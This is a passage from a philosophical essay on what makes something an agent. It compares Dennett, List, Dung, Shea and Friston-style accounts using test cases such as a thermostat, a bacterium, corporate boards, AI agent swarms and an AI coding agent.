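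He then applies this idea to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of squares, each either on or off, and one rule determines each step. If exactly two of a square's eight neighbours are on, the square stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the square is on at the next step. If any other number are on, it is off at the next step.

We can naturally describe the behaviour of some groups of squares without mentioning squares. In a "glider", five squares are on, and after four steps the same shape reappears one square further along a diagonal, although no square has moved. Much larger arrangements can work as a computer, so in principle one could play chess. An observer could predict its moves perfectly by applying the rule to every square, but would have to calculate the states of trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who treated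 the arrangement as a chess player could often predict its next move by looking for a good move.

This improves on Dennett's earlier reply to the Martians who can predict everything from physics, because the shorter description is available even if they are clever enough not to need it. But some real patterns, such as the bars and the ticking of a clock, are not agents. Compression supports agenthood only if the short description depends on treating the system as having beliefs and goals.

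An interpretation can also contain most of the information. With a long enough translation table, we could match the movements of a rock's molecules to a game of chess. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test. If a system really contains a pattern, a short program should be enough to interpret the system as having it. The rock's translation table would fail because it would have to list the game move by move.

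### Rival interpretations of one person

Dennett accepts that there is sometimes no fact of the matter about what someone believes. Suppose Brown and Jones both predict what Ella will do by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their interpretations mostly agree, and their predictions are usually right. But Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett argues that both interpretations could go on succeeding equally well, and that nothing deeper would then make one of them the correct account of what she believes.

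Davidson took a less radical view, comparing different interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. On this view, what we say about someone's beliefs depends on the scheme we use, but the schemes describe the same facts. Dennett replied that the comparison fails for Brown and Jones, because their schemes make different predictions.

He is right about that, but Brown and Jones agree that Ella is an agent, so the example shows at most that there may be no fact about exactly what she believes. There might be no fact about whether something is an agent if a description in terms of goals and a purely mechanical one were equally short and accurate. That could happen with a thermostat, and perhaps with a bacterium, but it is hard to imagine with Ella.

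### Agency as a higher-level fact

The philosopher Christian List takes a more realist view in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. He argues that looking for agency in fundamental physics is like looking for unemployment there. Unemployment isn't a concept in quantum mechanics, but people really are unemployed.

List gives the example of two taxi drivers, one of whom takes him to Victoria Station and the other, the next day, to King's Cross. It would be extremely hard to say in physical terms what these journeys have in common, but it is easy once we say that each driver understood where List wanted to go and meant to take him there. He argues that if our best explanations of something can't do without a certain property, and that property is compatible with the rest of science, we are justified in regarding it as real, at least provisionally. Our best explanations of human behaviour treat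 people as agents, so we are justified in believing that they are.

This is a good argument about people, and it sensibly gives us no reason to call a thermostat an agent, since an engineer can explain everything a thermostat does without mentioning goals. A bacterium is less clear, because biologists disagree about whether biology needs the notion of purpose. But the argument concerns when to *believe* that something is an agent, not what makes it one. Bacteria presumably wouldn't stop being agents if somebody found a better chemical explanation of how they swim.

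List also uses levels to explain how an agent can have more than one option. Suppose a woman's brain must be in one of two exact physical states. Given the laws of physics, one leads to her drinking tea and the other to her drinking coffee. If both count as the same psychological state, that psychological state leaves both drinks possible, although her exact physical state allows only one. List says her choice really is open at the psychological level, and not just unknown to us, because whether something is determined depends on the level.

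The mathematics is correct, but a spinning coin also has a large-scale state that leaves both heads and tails possible. List replies that our theories of human behaviour distinguish options from chance outcomes, but they do so by treating people as agents. The maximisation criterion needed a sense of "could" that would help us identify agents, and List's sense applies only after we have identified them. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, goes further. He uses assumptions to which he thinks List is committed to construct a probabilistic model in which physical determinism makes it impossible for an agent to do otherwise.

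### Do physical causes already do all the work?

Even if we need to mention intentions to explain what people do, intentions may not cause anything. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument for this worry, called the exclusion argument. List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, discuss a version about free will:

1. An action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
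2. Any effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause at the same time.
3. Mental states aren't identical to physical states, but they supervene on them, which means that two people can't differ mentally without differing physically.
4. If an effect has a sufficient physical cause, nothing else at that time causes it, except in cases like that of two assassins who happen to shoot the same victim at once.
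5. So there are no free actions.

The argument also casts doubt on agenthood, because on causal theories of action nobody acts unless their mental states cause their movements. Davidson could reject premise 3, since he holds that a desire is a neural event under another description. List and Menzies accept premise 3 but reject premise 4.

They argue that a cause is something that makes a difference. C causes E if E would happen if C did, and wouldn't happen if C didn't. Suppose a flask of boiling water breaks. The exact movements of all the water molecules were sufficient to break it. But if the molecules had moved slightly differently, the water would still have been boiling and the flask would still have broken. If the water hadn't been boiling, the flask would have stayed whole. So the boiling made the difference, not the exact movements. Similarly, a woman's intention to raise her arm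 makes the difference to whether she raises it. With the same intention but slightly different neural activity, she would still have raised it, but she wouldn't have if she hadn't intended to.

This reply is strong, but List and Menzies recognise its limits. It works only if the effect would survive small changes in the physical state underlying the mental one, a condition they call realisation-insensitivity. If any slight change in the woman's neurons would have kept her arm down, her intention wouldn't be the only thing that made a difference. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether a particular action meets this condition. Kim could also object that a cause has to *produce* its effect, not just make a difference to it. List and Menzies answer that scientists testing for causes look for what makes a difference, not for some further force.

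A harder question is why we should compare the intention only with an exact brain state. Neuroscientists might discover a broader pattern of activity that is present whenever the woman intends to raise her arm and absent whenever she doesn't. Changing a few neurons wouldn't destroy that pattern, so the pattern would seem to make as much difference as the intention does. List and Menzies can reply that the same intention could occur in many patterns, but we would again have to find out how much the patterns vary.

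Like Potter and Mitchell's argument about patterns of neurons, the reply shows only that large-scale states can be causes, and it supports this equally well for boiling water and for intentions.

### Companies and their members

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company's members are not the only agents involved in what it does, even though it can't do anything unless some person does something. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed List about the book and about groups of AI agents. (This is Matija Franklin of Google DeepMind, not the Franklin who worked with Graesser.) List told them that an agent must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to interact with its surroundings to pursue those goals. A crowd flowing through a public space doesn't meet these conditions, but a suitably organised group can. He regards the Roman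 Catholic Church as one of the oldest surviving examples.

A group's beliefs may also differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should launch a product only if it is both safe and likely to sell:

| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
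| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. To act consistently, the company can't settle every question by majority vote. If it votes only on safety and sales, it will launch the product, although most of its directors think it shouldn't. In that case, we can't find out what the company will do just by asking its directors whether to launch.

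List and Menzies's account of causation suggests that the company's decision can be a cause as well. If the manager who signs the launch order had been ill, someone else would have signed it, but without the company's decision nobody would have. The company and the manager can both be agents, just as the boiling and the molecules can both be real. But if one owner decides everything, the company's decisions depend entirely on hers, and it is less clear that the company is an agent in addition to her.

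### Swarms of AI agents

By October 2026, when Franklin and Rachman published the interview, companies were running AI agents in large teams, often called swarms. Franklin asked whether these showed early signs of group agency or were still just collections of individual agents. List called the developments scary for society but fascinating to study, and compared them to how groups of people can outperform their members.

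His example was a study from the 1990s by Nicholas Miller, who works on how to combine votes and preferences. Miller took multiple-choice exams from the University of Maryland and invented a student who always gave the most common answer in the class. This "plurality student" did much better on average than the real ones. The effect is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. If three students each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

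0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

With eleven such students it is right about 92 per cent of the time.

The plurality student does very well in exams but isn't an agent, because it is only a way of counting answers and isn't trying to pass. A swarm could also solve harder problems than any of its members can without being an agent itself. Under List's conditions, its agenthood depends on whether the swarm as a whole keeps track of its surroundings and pursues a goal. One could test this by removing some members, or giving them false information, and seeing whether the others compensate. If they do, the swarm has a better claim to be an agent than a crowd does, though it may still be only several agents who share a goal, like neighbours searching for a lost child.

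List thinks company law could serve as a template for AI systems. When a company causes harm and no individual is to blame, a court can hold the company liable and make it pay. If nobody could be liable for the harm a swarm causes, that harm would be like harm from an avalanche. However, a company has assets a court can take, and List asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system. Making something liable also doesn't show that it is an agent. Under maritime law, people can sometimes bring a claim against a ship itself and have it sold to pay them, though nobody thinks the ship did anything wrong.

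## Combined and graded criteria

Liability fails as a test for agenthood because ships can be held liable. Autonomy, maximisation and origination also fail, at least in their simplest versions, but on different cases. A clock is independent of its surroundings but doesn't maintain itself. A rock's behaviour fits a valuation function, even though the rock doesn't direct its own rolling. Combining the criteria might therefore work better than using any one of them alone.

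### Requiring all of them, or any of them

Let A be the set of things that meet one criterion, and B the set of things that meet another. Then

A ∩ B ⊆ A ⊆ A ∪ B.

Requiring both criteria can only shorten the list of agents compared with using one alone. We then admit a non-agent only if it meets both, but we exclude every agent that fails either. Accepting either criterion can only lengthen the list, since we exclude an agent only if it fails both and admit every non-agent that meets at least one.

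To apply this to the seven test cases, we have to choose a version of each criterion. A system should pass the maximisation criterion only if a goal predicts its behaviour better than a mechanical description does, and if it would behave differently when something else served the goal better. The origination criterion can't require the source of an action to supply its own energy, because that would exclude the gliding bird, or to have no earlier causes, because that would admit the uranium atom.

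| Case | Behavioural autonomy | Constitutive autonomy | Discriminating maximisation | Origination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling rock | No | No | No | No |
| Clock | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Gliding bird | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Game-playing program that no longer learns | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed |
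| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reasons for the disputed cells are:

- **Thermostat, behavioural autonomy.** A two-degree band gives it some memory, but all it remembers is the temperature of the room.
- **Thermostat, maximisation.** Saying that it wants the room warm may help a householder but not an engineer, and the thermostat would go on switching on a cooler in a cold room.
- **Thermostat, origination.** It compensates for an open window, but it has no obvious beliefs or desires, and an engineer connected its strip to its switch.
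- **Bacterium, maximisation.** It finds food in many different surroundings, but a simple rule about chemical concentrations may predict its swimming just as well.
- **Bacterium, origination.** The state of the whole cell affects how it swims, but Dretske would object that evolution settled its responses, not its own learning.
- **Program, behavioural autonomy.** Nobody chooses its moves during a game, but the position settles its reply.
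- **Program, maximisation.** "It wants to win" predicts its moves very well, but Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a frozen policy as an agent.
- **Program, origination.** Its past learning explains its moves, which is enough for Butlin, but Davidson would also require beliefs and desires.

Requiring all four criteria correctly admits the bird and the person and excludes the rock and the clock. But it admits the bacterium only if the bacterium meets both of the criteria that are disputed in its case. Requiring a system to meet at least one criterion is certain to admit the bacterium, but it also wrongly admits the clock.

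A compromise is to require any two of the criteria. This classifies all the clear cases correctly, since the clock meets only one and the bacterium meets at least two. But the only reason for choosing two is that it gives the answers we wanted, which fits Franklin and Graesser's suspicion that people base their definitions of "agent" on their favourite examples.

Constitutive autonomy alone gets the clear cases right, but only because they don't include a candle flame, which it would wrongly count as an agent. Also requiring discriminating maximisation would exclude the flame, since we can predict its behaviour from chemistry without mentioning goals, but it might exclude the bacterium for the same reason. Even Barandiaran and colleagues' careful combination of three conditions excludes their insect-like robot.

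Combining criteria doesn't make them clearer either. If we can't explain without mentioning an agent what it is for a system to guide its own movements, adding that the system must also maintain itself won't help.

### Five dimensions instead of one answer

Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes that we stop looking for a single yes-or-no property and describe each system by a profile with five dimensions:

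- **Goal-directedness.** At the minimal level, there are states that the system seeks in many situations and maintains when something disturbs them. At a high level, it represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to choose.
- **Autonomy.** At the minimal level, the system can start behaving without somebody deliberately setting it off. At a high level, it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
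- **Efficacy.** The system affects the world without anyone else's help. A system has none if it only gives information to a person who then acts, and a low level if it acts under a person's supervision.
- **Planning.** The system has learned to do things that are useful only because of what they make possible later.
- **Intentionality.** The system acts for reasons. Dung suggests that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and endorse or revise them, is enough for this.

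Psychologists can test for a high level of goal-directedness in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unpleasant. If the rat presses less when it next sees the lever, it is taking the food's value into account. If it presses as before, it is acting from habit.

Dung interprets minimal goal-directedness as Dennett would, so a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps us to predict, understand or control it. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. Dung doesn't discuss the thermostat, but it does maintain a state, and attributing a goal to it is useful to some people. If that is enough, the profiles come out roughly like this:

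| Dimension | Thermostat | Bacterium | AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal | At least minimal, perhaps high |
| Autonomy | Minimal | Minimal | Works alone once it has a task |
| Efficacy | High | High | Depends on supervision |
| Planning | None | None | Yes |
| Intentionality | None | None | Unclear |

The thermostat and the bacterium have the same profile. The thermostat scores highly for efficacy because it heats a real room without help. The bacterium scores nothing for planning because Dung counts only learned behaviour, and its way of finding food evolved. The bacterium might count as more goal-directed because it seeks and avoids more things, though a heating system with enough sensors could match it.

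### A current AI agent

Dung's paper describes language models that produced only text, and only when prompted, so he denied that they had autonomy or efficacy unless they were augmented. People have since augmented them a great deal. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026) describes AI agents that act to change the world and that form, simulate and evaluate plans. An engineer gives a coding agent a task, and the agent works out the sub-goals and how to achieve them.

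It is debatable whether needing a request makes the coding agent less autonomous, since a plumber also waits for somebody to call. But the plumber has aims apart from the customer's, whereas Chai and Railton note that people still supply most of the end goals of AI agents. At a symposium in May 2026, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre similarly argued that AI agents interact and adapt but don't direct themselves, because their goals come from outside (summarised in Facal, 2026, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*).

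The coding agent has little efficacy if an engineer approves each change, and more if it changes working software by itself. A driverless car, another of Chai and Railton's examples, has high efficacy because it has to avoid accidents without time to consult anyone.

Intentionality is the hardest dimension to assess. A coding agent can explain why it chose one repair over another and revise that choice when somebody points out a flaw, but its explanation may not describe what produced the choice. Dung recommends drawing evidence from both a system's verbal reasoning and methods for tracking its internal representations. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) avoids the problem by not requiring agents to have humanlike mental states.

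### When we need a yes or a no

Profiles don't always show which of two systems has more agency. Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as highly on every dimension and higher on some. He also says people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, are agents who lack efficacy but score highly on everything else. By his rule, such a person doesn't have more agency than a thermostat, because the thermostat has more efficacy. We could avoid this by giving the dimensions different weights, but Dung provides none.

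He argues that a system that isn't even minimally goal-directed isn't an agent at all and can't have a real score on the other dimensions, since its independence and influence would serve no purpose. His example is a robot that moves entirely at random. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on goal-directedness alone, and the other four dimensions only describe what kind of agent it is. If attributing a goal to the thermostat isn't useful enough, it scores zero on every dimension, including efficacy, even though it still heats the room.

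People can also agree on a system's profile but disagree about whether it is an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports that Barandiaran and Almendros concluded in 2025 that current large language models are not agents. Someone who thinks an agent must maintain itself could accept every entry in the coding agent's profile and still deny that it is an agent.

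In Facal's summary, the philosopher Jeff Sebo advises asking which capacities matter for the question at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents. He distinguishes minimal agency, intentional agency (which adds beliefs, desires and intentions) and rational agency (which adds reflection on them). His advice is useful for deciding how to treat an AI system, because we can set a practical threshold without a theory of agency, just as a fairground can set a minimum height for its rides without a theory of what makes someone tall. But whether a woman jumped off a cliff or fell is a yes-or-no question, and we can't answer it from her scores for planning and efficacy.

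### Unity of purpose

A profile also leaves open whether its dimensions belong to a single agent. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that an agent's goals have to fit together to some degree. In an April 2026 post about the paper, he imagines standing at a buffet, where he wants both food and his friends' respect, so he avoids gorging himself. If he kept switching between giving up food for respect and giving up respect for food, he would keep undermining himself, however cleverly he pursued each goal.

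Shea thinks philosophers have overlooked this requirement because Dennett's approach includes it automatically. We can't interpret a system as a rational pursuer of goals unless its behaviour is fairly coherent. But realists think that goals are actual representations inside the system, and a system could contain many conflicting representations. Realists therefore need to add that agents have mechanisms for keeping their goals coherent. Shea treats the sophistication of these mechanisms as a further dimension of agency, and accepts that a good deal of incoherence is normal in humans.

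A thermostat has unity of purpose only because it has just one purpose. Suppose a room has one thermostat that heats it whenever it is below 22 degrees and another that cools it whenever it is above 20. At 21 degrees both run, and each undoes the other's work. An engineer could prevent this by adding a switch that stops them from running together. The two thermostats would then form one coherent system, but it is hard to believe that adding the switch would create an agent.

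The bacterium does better. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, describe a simplified creature based on *E. coli* that adds up the signals from its receptors before it either swims on or turns. Because a single total controls the swimming, the receptors can't send the creature in two directions at once. This is a simple coherence mechanism, only slightly more sophisticated than the engineer's switch.

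Unity of purpose therefore seems more useful for deciding whether a system is one agent or several than for deciding whether it contains any agents at all. For example, it might help us decide whether a swarm of AI agents counts as a single agent, since each member could be competent while the swarm kept undoing its own work.

### Modelling what one could do

In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) proposes a single essential property for both natural and artificial agents, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. On this view, an agent can represent what would happen if it did one thing and what would happen if it did another.

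In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) develop the idea with Friston's free energy principle, which describes organisms as keeping their observations close to what their internal models predict. For a model m, an observation o and hidden states of the world s, free energy is

F = −log P(o | m) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)].

The first term is how surprising the observation is. If a bacterium's model gives a probability of 0.9 to food being at its receptors, finding food has a surprise of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and finding none has a surprise of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. The second term measures how far the system's guess about the world, Q(s), is from the best guess it could make given the observation. This term is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise.

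A system can reduce its free energy, F, by improving its guess or by acting to change what it observes. Beni and Friston think a great many things fit this description, including the weather. They reserve the term "genuine agency" for systems that can also work out the free energy they should expect after each of several possible actions, and choose accordingly.

The thermostat clearly fails this test. It reacts to the current temperature and does not represent what the room would be like if it left the heater off. The bacterium seems to fail too. Corcoran and colleagues' creature compares its present error with its previous one, swims on if the error has shrunk, and turns in a random direction if it has grown. It never works out where either choice would take it. Beni and Friston accept this consequence and say that a single cell may lack advanced agency.

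If the bacterium is clearly an agent, this is a false negative. Corcoran and colleagues use the same mathematics and also emphasise counterfactual models, but they treat such models as the mark of cognition and still call the simple creature an agent. The mathematics doesn't determine which word to use. Beni and Friston say they chose "genuine" for want of a better word and don't regard other kinds of goal-directedness as counterfeit. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) adopts a similar definition and states that it does so because its subject is the kind of agency people show when they deliberate.

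The definition also relies on the word "actions". A satnav calculates what would happen if the driver took the motorway or the coast road, but these are the driver's possible actions, not the satnav's. To explain why the satnav isn't an agent, we need an account of what makes an action a system's own, which the ability to model outcomes doesn't provide.

### Is agency a natural kind?

Davoody Beni's search for an essential property assumes that agents form a natural kind, a category that supports reliable generalisations. Gold is a natural kind because we can test a few samples and predict how others will melt and conduct electricity. Weeds have little in common except that gardeners don't want them, so they don't form a natural kind.

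Millgram thinks "agent" works like Wittgenstein's example of "game", which covers many activities that resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. His main evidence is that every interesting claim about what agents have in common turns out to have exceptions. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, replies that the exceptions may only mean that nobody has found the right account yet. People invented games, so we can be fairly sure that games have no hidden nature, but we can't assume this about agents. The reply is a good one, since gold was a natural kind even though nobody could say what it was for most of history.

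Millgram's better argument compares ways of organising action to styles of programming. Programmers invented structured programming to solve certain problems, and it would be silly to argue that all programs must have that structure. Ways of organising action may likewise be inventions, with more to come, so we shouldn't expect to find a fixed nature behind them. Walden concludes that agency is an essentially contested kind, like art. But programs in different styles have much in common, and computer scientists have proved theorems that apply to all of them. New ways of acting could similarly be new ways of doing the same general thing.

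A natural kind also doesn't need a single essence. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) explains homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that tend to occur together because of causal mechanisms. Biological species are the usual example. Tigers share many features because of common ancestry and interbreeding, but some tigers lack some of them, and the boundaries of a species can be vague.

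Agency in organisms looks like such a cluster. Bacteria, birds and people all maintain themselves, sense their surroundings and pursue food. Chai and Railton describe a mechanism that could keep these properties together: organisms better at pursuing goals were better at surviving and reproducing, which allowed still better ways of doing so to evolve. *Three types of constraints in the space of agents* suggests more generally that common pressures make most conceivable designs for agents extremely unlikely.

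But engineers can separate properties that evolution kept together. We can infer from a bacterium's pursuit of food that it has a metabolism and will die without one, but we can infer neither from a program's pursuit of checkmate. The cluster may therefore show only that *organisms* are a natural kind. Biologists such as Svensson deny that agency explains anything even in organisms. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, accepts that explanatory value is a fair test, and sets two requirements for a scientific account of agency in organisms, one of which is that agency be indispensable to explanation.

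Chai and Railton answer the problem of artefacts by treating agency as a functional kind. They list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They group these because the capacities work together, whatever the system is made of. A sponge larva that swims to a good spot on a reef has some of them, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, but a motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any.

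Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models supports this answer, because it is a generalisation about agents that doesn't depend on what they are made of. But it doesn't cover bacteria, so the most reliable generalisations may hold for narrower groups, such as planners or self-maintaining systems, rather than for all agents.

Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, asks whether more complex agents have everything that simpler ones have plus some extra capacities, or whether the extra capacities transform the rest. If a person's hunger is a bacterium's food-seeking with planning added, studying bacteria should teach us something about people. We may learn much less if planning changes what hunger is, so that a person can fast for a cause or save a meal for a friend.
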